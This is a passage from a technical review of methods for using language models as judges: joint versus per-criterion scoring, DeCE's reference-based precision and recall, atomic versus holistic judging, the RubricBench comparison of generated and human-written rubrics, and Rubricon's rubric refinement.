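Four of the 27 changes were significant when tested individually: the gains of Luna and Gemini on essays, Luna's loss on long answers and Gemini's loss on assistant replies. After the main correction for multiple tests, only the two gains on essays remained significant. Another 16 comparisons showed that the two modes were within 5 points of each other, and 7 were inconclusive. Without the essays, the overall change was −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, none of them significant.

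Scoring all the criteria in one call did not lower accuracy on most panels, as it should have if carry-over seriously harmed these judges. The two significant losses are consistent with carry-over, but each affected only one of the three judges. One possible reason these results differ from the GPT-4o results is that all three newer judges reasoned before answering, so they could consider each criterion before writing any verdict.

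Scoring the criteria one at a time instead of all together still changed many individual verdicts: 24.3% for Luna, 11.6% for Gemini and 22.6% for DeepSeek. Some of this is noise, since repeating an identical call that scored all the criteria together changed 7.4% to 13.8% of the verdicts on a sample of items. On that sample, switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the call did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. However, the main runs in the two modes were eight days apart, and an unannounced model update in between could explain part of the difference.

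These results concern single criteria, but most users want an overall verdict. Carry-over could make that verdict worse even if accuracy on each criterion stays the same, because errors in the same direction do not cancel when scores are added. By the averaging formula given earlier, lowering the correlation between the errors on five criteria from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the error variance of their average by a third. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two modes without testing merged scores, so separate calls might still produce better overall verdicts.

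### Lost context and cost

Besides their cost, separate calls have the drawback that a judge given only one criterion may penalise flaws that other criteria already cover. For example, a judge that scores an essay's syntax without being told that grammar is scored separately may lower the syntax score for grammar errors, so the essay is marked down for them twice.

The essay results give this argument some support. All three judges were far stricter than the human raters. With a separate call for each criterion, Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low and Gemini's 0.77. When these judges saw all six criteria together, the gaps shrank to 1.05 and 0.67 levels. But DeepSeek became slightly stricter, and its accuracy did not improve.

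Luna's results on individual criteria also fit another explanation, that the joint call pulled the scores for different criteria closer together. Its accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, while its accuracy on cohesion, which had been by far the highest of those reported, fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. Carry-over would then have raised accuracy on most criteria by making the scores less harsh, without making Luna better at telling strengths and weaknesses apart.

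Scoring all criteria in one call cut the number of calls by 80%, but it cut the cost by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. In either mode, the judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion, and this output, together with the reasoning before it, makes up most of the cost. Some providers also charge less for instructions that are the same in every call, which mainly lowers the cost of separate calls. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose a joint call for their checklists of about 13 questions partly because the judge then has to process a long conversation only once.

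Separate calls therefore cost about 1.8 times as much as joint calls for Luna and Gemini. With separate calls, Luna also produced about twice as much reasoning, and the other two judges produced about 1.5 times as much, but accuracy did not generally improve.

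## Judging against a reference answer

In most of the schemes above, a model writes the criteria for a good response, so they are limited by what it has learned. A model that hasn't learned that a medical malpractice claim in Minnesota requires two affidavits will not write a criterion for the second one. An expert's answer to the same question can supply the missing requirement. Another model's answer is a weaker substitute, such as the GPT-4 answers that Saha and colleagues gave their judge for maths and coding.

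A judge with a reference answer can measure a response's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the response's claims that the reference supports. Recall, or completeness, is the share of the reference's content that the response covers.

### How DeCE works

In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) describe DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation), which they developed at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters and tested on 224 questions about US law. Attorney editors wrote the questions and a "gold" answer to each. Each gold answer is divided into Required Information, which a complete response must contain, and Helpful Information, such as further cases that support the point.

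The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, uses two prompts for precision and two for recall. For precision, it lists every principle, condition and legal source in the response, then marks each one as supported by the gold answer or not. For recall, it turns the Required Information into yes/no questions, then marks the response on each. It marks all the items in a list in one call.

In a published example about affidavits in Minnesota malpractice cases, the judge finds six elements in the response, and the gold answer supports four of them, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The Required Information yields four criteria, and the response meets three, so recall is 0.75.

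Yu and colleagues merge the two into an F2 score, which gives more weight to recall:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. The example scores 0.73. A response whose claims are all supported but which covers only half of the required content scores 0.56. A complete response with only half of its claims supported scores 0.83. That may seem lenient for legal advice, but lawyers can often cite several valid cases for the same point, and the gold answer may list only some of them.

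### Agreement with legal experts

Four lawyers employed by the company, each with at least ten years' experience, scored the precision and recall of 100 responses, with one lawyer per response. The responses came from five models answering 20 questions. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the lawyers', measured by Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

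| Judge | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score from 0 to 4 | – | – | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| G-Eval | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPTScore | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

G-Eval and GPTScore gave one score for precision and one for recall. RAGChecker splits both texts into claims and checks each against the other text. (An appendix gives G-Eval's F2 correlation as 0.48 instead of 0.42.)

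All the judges saw the expert's gold answer, so access to it does not explain DeCE's advantage. The direct judge also had a detailed prompt, with a description of each grade, worked examples and an instruction to penalise only missing Required Information. But it made one call where DeCE made several, and Yu and colleagues did not test self-consistency.

DeCE's advantage is entirely in recall, since GPTScore did equally well on precision. RAGChecker also splits the texts into claims but had the lowest correlation on recall, so splitting can't be the whole reason. RAGChecker treats every claim in the gold answer as equally important and so penalises a response for leaving out a case that is merely helpful, while DeCE benefits from the attorney editors' decision about what is essential.

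The choice of F2 also favours DeCE. Yu and colleagues gave recall more weight partly because DeCE's recall agreed better with the lawyers than its precision did. For GPTScore and G-Eval, precision agreed better than recall.

A more serious problem is that the lawyers' scores had the same form as DeCE's: they judged recall by checking whether a response met each criterion. The lawyers and DeCE probably used the same list of criteria, extracted by the model, while the other judges did not. This would raise DeCE's correlation with the lawyers' scores even if the list omitted something that matters to a lawyer.

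The lawyers also gave GPT-4o's responses an overall grade from 0 to 4 (on 224 responses according to the main text, 244 according to the appendix). The direct judge's scores correlated more strongly with these grades than DeCE's did (0.59 compared with 0.46), and the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. So each method agreed best with people who had judged in the same way. Judging by the headline figures of 0.78 and 0.35, DeCE is good at predicting lawyers' criterion-by-criterion marks, but a user who wants to know what a lawyer would think of the whole response would have done better with the direct judge.

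Chance is unlikely to explain the main gap either. If the 100 responses were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0.69 to 0.85 for DeCE and 0.16 to 0.51 for the direct judge. The true intervals are wider because the five responses to each question share a gold answer and a list of criteria.

### How good were the criteria?

Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the model had extracted for the 224 questions. They left 855 unchanged, reworded 117 (11.95%), rejected 7 and added 20. Yu and colleagues conclude that experts need only do light checking. But each question has about four criteria on average, so the errors affect many questions, and the experts accepted the full list without changes for just 54.5% of the 224.

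Some of the changes could reverse a verdict. One criterion required the response to cite either of two named cases about the liability of towns. The experts added "or another relevant case" because a response that cited an equally good precedent could otherwise fail.

The precision scores have the same weakness, and the experts did not correct it there. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of only about 0.42. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more comprehensive but occasionally inaccurate. Yet the direct judge gave 71.3% of Gemini's responses its top grade, which the prompt reserved for fully correct answers. More likely, many of the "unsupported" claims were true but missing from the gold answer, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge can happen. Precision here measures how much of a response the reference supports, so a long, accurate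 response can score badly.

The judge dates from 2024, but the method is still in use. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used DeCE to evaluate answers to legal questions in *Thomson*, a report on Thomson Reuters' own language model. They advise developers to derive criteria from each gold answer and weight them by necessity, for instance as must-have, should-have and nice-to-have. They also write that DeCE closes most of the gap between a simple model judge and agreement among human experts. The correlations they cite cannot show this, because only one lawyer assessed each response, so nobody measured agreement between lawyers.

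### Splitting the response or the reference

DeCE differs from a direct judge in several ways at once. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, kept more of them equal. The judge always saw the same question, reference and response, and answered in a single call. Zhang compared four sets of instructions, all about equally detailed:

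- Response-side splitting: break the response into claims and check each against the reference.
- Reference-side splitting: break the reference into claims and check whether the response covers each.
- Two-sided splitting: do both.
- Holistic judging: consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, without listing claims. This is a form of direct judging.

In every design, the judge itself determines how the claims combine into a verdict of "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A correct response that omits part of the reference should count as "partially supported".

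One question in the test is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. According to the reference, construction started on 28 July 1923 but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The response gives only the first date, so it is accurate but omits half of the reference.

| Text that the judge splits | Claim | Found in the other text? |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | Yes |
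| Reference | Construction started on 28 July 1923 | Yes |
| Reference | Work on the arch began on 26 October 1928 | No |

Response-side splitting produces a list with one claim, which passes. The arch is not on the list, so the judge never checks it. Reference-side splitting puts the arch on the list, and the judge finds it missing from the response. In DeCE's terms, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 judged this response "supported" with response-side splitting and "partially supported" with both reference-side splitting and holistic judging.

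A response can get full precision by making one claim that the reference supports, even if it leaves out everything else. Recall does not fall when a response adds a false claim. For example, a response that gave both dates and then claimed that the bridge opened in 1950 would still get full recall under reference-side splitting, although the bridge opened in 1932.

### Results on three datasets

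Zhang used 200 questions from each of three public datasets and made two responses to each question, giving 400 rows per dataset. One response was an exact copy of the reference, labelled "supported". The other depended on the dataset. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. For both, a program made the second response by keeping the first half of the answers, and labelled it "partially supported". TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and the second response was an incorrect answer labelled "unsupported". The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

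| Dataset | Judge | Response-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
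| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini performed poorly on ASQA with response-side splitting, given that a judge that always answered "supported" would score 50%. They recognised only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete responses, compared with 87% and 74.5% with reference-side splitting.

On QAMPARI, response-side splitting did much better, perhaps because a list of two items is visibly shorter than a list of five, but with every judge it still did worse than holistic judging. Holistic judging also did better on both datasets with a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang ran only with these two designs.

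On TruthfulQA the order was reversed, with response-side splitting beating holistic judging by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The difference was significant for Gemini and Sonnet. For example, one question asks which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, but the response is just the right-hand side. Opus called this partially supported when judging holistically, but correctly called it unsupported with response-side splitting. Checking each claim may help a judge notice a contradiction, although the differences here are small.

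Two-sided splitting should in principle combine the strengths of both methods, but on ASQA it did clearly worse than reference-side splitting alone, possibly because seeing a list of supported claims from the response makes the judge more lenient about a missing claim.

On ASQA, reference-side splitting used 28% to 29% more tokens than holistic judging, and two-sided splitting used 71% to 74% more. On QAMPARI, reference-side splitting used 63% to 69% more tokens for practically the same accuracy. Response-side splitting performed worse than holistic judging on both datasets and also used more tokens. On TruthfulQA, it used slightly fewer tokens than holistic judging.

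None of the responses covered the whole reference and also added a false claim, as the one in the invented example about the bridge's opening did. Reference-side splitting is least suited to catching this kind of error, so its lead over the other designs would probably shrink in a test that included it.

### One call, with the verdict first

DeCE lists the claims in one call and checks them in another, whereas the judge in Zhang's experiment did everything in one reply. The prompts asked for a structured reply with the verdict in the first field and the lists of claims after it. In 69% of the reference-side replies, there was no text outside this structure, so if the judges kept to the requested order, they usually gave the verdict before listing any claims.

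GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so it could not have gone through the claims before starting its reply. Its gain of 21 points over holistic judging may therefore come mainly from the instruction on what to look for. The experiment shows that this instruction matters, but it can't show how well judging in several steps would work.

The field names may also matter. On 50 rows from ASQA, Zhang combined the holistic instructions with the response-side field names, such as "supported claims". Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. With response-side splitting, it was 78% and 58%, respectively. Most of the gap between the two designs therefore appeared without an instruction to split the response. But each drop was only four or five rows.

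Zhang's main response-side prompt also did not mention completeness, unlike the holistic one, but this seems to matter less. A reworded response-side prompt that asked for completeness left Opus at 78% on the same rows, while three versions of the holistic prompt scored 88% to 94%.

A test on medical notes gives better evidence about separate scoring. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines whether judges detect errors in AI-written notes based on transcripts of medical consultations. G-Eval scored 0.890 at catching false additions but 0.568 on omissions. The best direct judge scored 0.634 on omissions, and a checklist of about 25 questions generated from the transcript scored 0.647. A method that listed about 62 facts from the transcript and checked the note for each one scored 0.817.

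The researchers then gave a direct judge the same list of facts but still asked for one overall score. On a separate set of notes, its score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. They estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the gap between a direct judge and the full method, and that judging each fact separately accounts for the rest. The list's share is uncertain because repeated runs of the best direct judge without the list ranged from 0.531 to 0.649.

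The direct judge that was given the list used only four different scores for 198 notes. Scores that coarse can hardly reflect one missing fact out of 62, while a count of covered facts drops by one for each omission. Separate scoring therefore seems to help find omissions, beyond what the content of the criteria contributes.

### What counts as complete?

In the Sydney example, the question was only when construction started. Many readers would accept 28 July 1923 as a full answer and regard the date of the arch as a bonus. The program that made the labels could not account for this.

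To check the labels, Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the program on nine. All nine were ASQA responses that the program had labelled partially supported and Zhang considered supported. One of these questions was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The response gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but omitted the date Congress passed the amendment, which the reference includes.

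The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct by each set of labels.

| Judge | Labels | Response-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Program | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | Zhang | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Program | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | Zhang | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Program | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | Zhang | 55 | 53 | 52 |

Response-side splitting ranks first with every judge when scored against Zhang's labels, and reference-side splitting ranks last. Response-side splitting leads holistic judging by only one or two rows. Zhang was also the only annotator and may have known the judges' verdicts.

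Still, the sample contained only ten of ASQA's incomplete responses, and Zhang accepted nine of them. Even with so few cases, this suggests that a person would accept more than half of the responses that the program labelled incomplete. The main results count a judge as wrong when it accepts these responses. Reference-side splitting's large lead on ASQA is therefore good evidence that it finds omissions, but not that it agrees better with people.

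Zhang also had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions, and labelled the full answers as supported. With reference-side splitting, the three judges accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Nobody checked the answers, so some may have been incomplete. Zhang made the partial versions by cutting the answers short, but a quarter of these were the full answer with an extra full stop. The labels are too unreliable to rank the designs.

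DeCE handles this problem better because the attorney editors had already marked which parts of the gold answer were required. The date of the arch could then go under Helpful Information, and the response would get full marks for recall. But the lawyers' overall grades still agreed better with the direct judge than with DeCE. In both studies, the decomposed judge did best when the standard was coverage of a list, and it lost its advantage when a person judged the response as a whole.

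### When there is no expert's answer

Most open-ended requests do not come with a reference answer. A model could write one, or list the acceptable answers, but it may leave things out without noticing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in such lists and found that models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

They found a similar weakness in programming. Models that were fairly good at judging whether code was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions, because they added requirements that were not in the task. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a known correct solution cut false rejections to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. Open-ended questions rarely have a known correct answer, so the same filter would be hard to apply to a generated rubric.

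## RubricBench: generated criteria against human-written ones

To measure how much worse judges do when they write their own criteria, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues wrote good criteria for the same requests and gave them to the same judges. Their benchmark, *RubricBench* (2026), covers 1,147 pairs of responses. They released it in March and presented it in July at ACL, a language processing conference.

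The judges picked the response that people preferred in 47% to 60% of pairs with generated criteria, and in 73% to 85% with human-written criteria. The gap is large, but it was measured on pairs selected to be hard. Most of the judges did nearly as well with no criteria as with generated ones.

### Pairs selected to mislead

The pairs come from existing datasets in which people had already chosen the better response. About 37% are general chat, 24% coding, 24% science and maths, 9% instruction following and 7% safety. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

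- The request combines several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon.
- The losing response looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models' written evaluations of the pair reveal at least two kinds of reasoning error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction. The paper leaves unclear whether these errors are in the responses or in the evaluations.

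Two annotators then wrote yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only what both agreed on. Most lists have four to six criteria, all unweighted. Writing criteria this way takes more work than having one person compare the two responses, so it is worth the effort mainly when developers use the same request to test many models.

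### Accuracy with and without a rubric

Zhang and colleagues tested seven judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge generated from the request, and with the human-written rubric. The table shows how often each judge chose the response that people preferred. Every judge had to pick a winner, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Generated | Human | Gain from generated | Further gain from human |
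|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 22.1 |

Whether the rubric was generated or human-written, the judge marked both responses on every criterion, explained each mark and then gave an overall verdict. Because the scoring and merging were the same, the gap of 22 to 28 points must come from the criteria. No experiment in the earlier sections isolates the effect of the criteria as well.

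A small test with people supports this. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human-written criteria, but only 61% of the time with criteria generated by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% of the time with the human-written criteria and 54% with its own. Better judges would therefore not have made up for the flaws in the generated criteria.

For the five judges that scored above 50% without a rubric, generated criteria added only 1.6 to 4.4 points. If the correlation between a judge's results with and without a rubric is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the two smallest gains could easily be due to chance.

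### Why a judge can score below chance

DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini would have done better by tossing a coin than they did without a rubric. This is possible because of how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. Suppose a judge simply picks the better-looking response in 30% of pairs and examines the content in the other 70%, where it is right 65% of the time. If the better-looking response deserves to win half the time, the judge's accuracy is

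0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 60.5%.

If the better-looking response always loses, the first term becomes zero and accuracy falls to 45.5%, even though the judge is the same. DeepSeek's 38.8% on RubricBench is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

A judge can also gain a lot just by paying less attention to appearance. DeepSeek's accuracy rose 19 points with a rubric, but the first 11 only brought it up to chance. Its accuracy on chat rose from 26.5% to 61.3%, while on science and maths it barely changed, from 56.0% to 55.6%.

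The criteria may not be the only reason for this. The published prompt for judging with a rubric tells the judge to ignore length and formatting unless a criterion mentions them. The prompt for judging without a rubric mentions length but not formatting, and better formatting was one of the traps that Zhang and colleagues selected for.

### What if the direct judge reasons first?

Judging with a rubric also makes the judge write a long analysis before its verdict. According to the paper's main text, the judge without a rubric gave its verdict with no explicit reasoning, but its prompt in the appendix includes an instruction to compare the responses and give thorough reasoning first. If the main text is right, some of the gain from generated criteria may come from the extra reasoning.

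In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with a direct judge that did have to reason first, using almost the same prompt as in the RubricBench appendix. The judge with generated criteria again marked both responses on each criterion before choosing a winner.

| Judge | Direct, with reasoning | Generated criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | +3.8 |
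| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | +7.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 60.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | −6.1 |
| Average | 58.0 | 58.2 | +0.2 |

On average, the generated criteria made no difference. GPT-4o-mini's direct accuracy was 56.1% in this test and 40.2% in the original, a difference of 16 points, which is more than twice what generated criteria had added. The differences for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, which normally reason before answering regardless of the prompt, were only 1.5 and 3.2 points. One would expect this pattern if Zhang and colleagues' direct judges wrote no reasoning, although other differences in the set-up could have contributed.

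Generated criteria lowered accuracy on benchmarks with fewer traps. Sun and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where its average accuracy was 87.0% as a direct judge and 78.5% with generated criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a similar result from Shen and colleagues, in which simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. Accuracy probably fell in Sun and colleagues' test partly because they told the judge to use only the listed criteria, so it had to ignore any error that the list did not cover.

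### What the generated criteria lacked

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five generation methods with the human-written ones. Three of the methods (TICK, CheckEval and RocketEval) are the checklist schemes described earlier. Recall is the share of human criteria that at least one generated criterion matched.

| Method | Criteria per request | Recall | Generated criteria that matched none |
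|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Zhang and colleagues call the last column the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators did not write it. Long lists are bound to contain many such criteria. Even if OpenRubric's 15.4 criteria included one match for each of five human criteria, about two thirds would match no human criterion.

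The matching was also strict, because another model, Qwen3-30B, counted two criteria as a match only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail both. Its decisions agreed with people's on 79% of a sample of 200. If about 70% of the sample had no match, chance agreement would be 58% and Cohen's kappa would be only 0.5.

The choice of matching rule can greatly change the result. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated criteria with doctors' criteria from HealthBench. The overlap score, which combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match, was about 0.5 when the matching model could give partial credit for similarity. It fell to as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other.

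More overlap also doesn't reliably mean better verdicts. CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because people choose its broad aspects, but with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge its accuracy was 53.8%, below OpenRubric's 57.8%. Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that training a model to write better criteria made it more accurate at predicting preferences but made its rubrics less faithful.

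Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary and how rigid each criterion was. It gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones, and the highest rigidity rating to 12.8% and 7.7%, respectively. These differences seem too small to explain an accuracy gap of more than 20 points. The criteria missing from the generated lists probably matter more than the unnecessary ones in them.

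### More criteria and more revision

Generating more rubrics did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the problem was not bad luck in the sampling. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the model revise its rubric did not help either. Over two rounds, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%.

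With human criteria, even a small random selection was useful. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two of them and 85.3% with up to eight. Suppose that only one criterion in a list of five separated the two responses. Two randomly chosen criteria would include it 40% of the time, so if the judge otherwise did no better than without a rubric, its accuracy would be

0.4 × 85.3 + 0.6 × 56.4 = 68.0%.

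The actual figure is 7 points higher, which suggests that several of the human criteria usually favour the same response. The judge can then misapply one criterion and still reach the right verdict.

Some of the published human criteria fit the responses very closely. One request gives a sum of 120,000 and a period of 30 years and asks what the savings will be, but gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the response to ask for the missing information and not to calculate anything from guessed figures. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates the savings. An expert could foresee both kinds of response, but the annotators may also have known that the benchmark was meant to contain traps, which the models were not told. The comparison would be fairer if the model were told, before writing its criteria, that the request might be ambiguous or impossible.

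### A request that nobody can fulfil

In another example, the user wants generic Java code that converts all SQL queries into queries for the database MongoDB. SQL is a large language, and some of its features have no direct equivalent in MongoDB, so no short program can do this. Response A gives a partial converter based on text patterns but claims that the code handles all cases. Response B explains that full coverage is unrealistic and proposes a version for a limited set of queries.

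| | Human criteria | Generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "All cases" | Must acknowledge that this is unrealistic | Treated as a requirement |
| Scope | Must state which queries the code supports and which it excludes | No criterion |
| Code | Must work for the stated queries | Must use particular libraries and design patterns |
| Winner | B | A |

The generated list of criteria looks thorough but has no criterion for whether the task is possible. It names libraries and design patterns that an experienced programmer might well recommend but that the user did not ask for. Response B then loses for being incomplete, although its honesty about the limits is the main reason to prefer it.

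The error occurs before the judge receives either response. Scoring each criterion in a separate call or using a better merging rule would not correct it, because no set of weights can give credit for a requirement that is not on the list. More criteria of the same kind would only increase A's lead. A direct judge might still detect the problem when it reads B's explanation.

Safety requests show the same pattern. In one, the user wants a graphic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human criteria require a refusal, while the generated ones require the details the user asked for. Gemini-3-Flash chose the preferred response in 25.3% of the safety pairs with generated criteria and in 91.3% with human criteria. This failure may be easier to fix than the one with the converter, because the model can presumably recognize that some requests call for a refusal. A developer could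 add a standing criterion that the response must follow the content policy.

In tests on medical questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that generated criteria may capture the general intent of a request but lack the detailed clinical requirements that people write.

### Generated criteria detect damage better than improvement

Skalnes and colleagues measured how useful generated criteria are by editing responses. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, then changed its answers as little as possible so that they either met or failed every criterion in a generated rubric. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the answers before and after the change on criteria written by doctors. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B generated the rubrics.

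When the answers failed the generated criteria, they also lost 55% to 70% of the doctors' criteria they had met. Meeting all the generated criteria gained them few of the doctors' criteria they had previously failed, and the improvement was significant only with Opus 5's rubrics, at a net 11%.

An answer rewritten to fail a whole list is likely to be bad by any standard, so the large losses don't prove that the two lists have much in common. Changing one criterion at a time gives better evidence. When an answer was changed to fail a generated criterion it had met, it also newly failed at least one of the doctors' criteria in 43% to 53% of cases. When an answer was changed to meet a generated criterion it had failed, it newly met one of the doctors' criteria in only 13% to 18% of cases.

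Generated criteria thus seem to cover the basics that a good model already gets right, but often miss what its answer still lacks. This would explain why they help so little on RubricBench. If both responses get the basics right, the verdict depends on something the generated list probably omits.

### Errors with the right criteria

Even with human-written criteria, the judges were wrong on about 15% to 27% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe four kinds of error, with one example of each, but do not report how common they are.

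In a programming example, one criterion required a complete replacement for a function. Response A supplied it, but response B gave only a fragment. The judge correctly noted that B failed this criterion but still chose B because it explained the problem better. If a program had counted the marks instead, the better explanation would not have offset the failure.

Counting the criteria each response meets can also lead to the wrong choice. In another example, the user requested a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Response A was a screenplay about an invented player. Response B named a real player but put him in a college setting, and it was not a screenplay. The judge marked both as failing the NFL requirement and chose A because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues call this an error because the judge let minor requirements make up for essential ones. But the rubric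 has no weights, so the judge had no information about which criteria the annotators considered essential.

For a question about drinking water, both responses met every criterion. The rules did not allow a tie, so the judge picked a winner based on a consideration that was not in the rubric.

The fourth example is the SQL converter again. This time, the judge chose response B because its code could be compiled, although the part meant to convert the queries contained only comments. Zhang and colleagues count this verdict as wrong, but in their first account of the example they described B as the better response, with working code. The two accounts contradict each other unless they concern different pairs of responses to the same request.

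In all four examples, at least part of the difficulty is in merging the marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding weights or separating essential criteria from optional ones. That would help with the quarterback example, but essential criteria become minimum requirements, which cause their own problems when a judge makes mistakes, as T-Tech's fixed rule showed.

Other errors come from the scoring, the criteria or the labels. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong on 194 pairs when it used human criteria. They studied the 42 of these that their own method, which learns its criteria from preference data, also got wrong. They attributed 18 to personal taste, 19 to criteria that the judge could not apply reliably, such as whether a response starts with a verb, and 5 to probable mistakes in the labels. In some of the other 152 pairs, the human criteria caused the error. For example,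 one user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human criteria rewarded completeness, so the judge preferred a long email with extra topics to the short one that people had chosen.

### Does Rubricon narrow the gap?

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, published by Handshake AI in October 2026) presents a method meant to improve generated criteria by testing them on example responses. The method needs no human labels. It uses responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, and assumes that the strong model's are usually better.

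GPT-5.1 first writes five draft rubrics after reading the request and some of the strong model's responses. A cheaper judge, GPT-5 mini, then checks the example responses against every criterion. For each criterion c, the method calculates

e(c) = (share of strong responses that meet c) − (share of weak responses that meet c),

and it keeps the draft with the highest average. If 80% of the strong responses and 30% of the weak ones meet a criterion, e is 0.5.

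The next stage adds criteria. Some come from the four rejected drafts and some from requirements in the request that the rubric doesn't cover. To find others, a model writes a deliberately bad response and one designed to meet the whole rubric. A separate reviewer then looks for faults in both without seeing the rubric, and any fault the rubric missed becomes a new criterion. The method then deletes criteria with an e below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak response could easily meet. Tkachenko and colleagues ran the adding and deleting stages twice.

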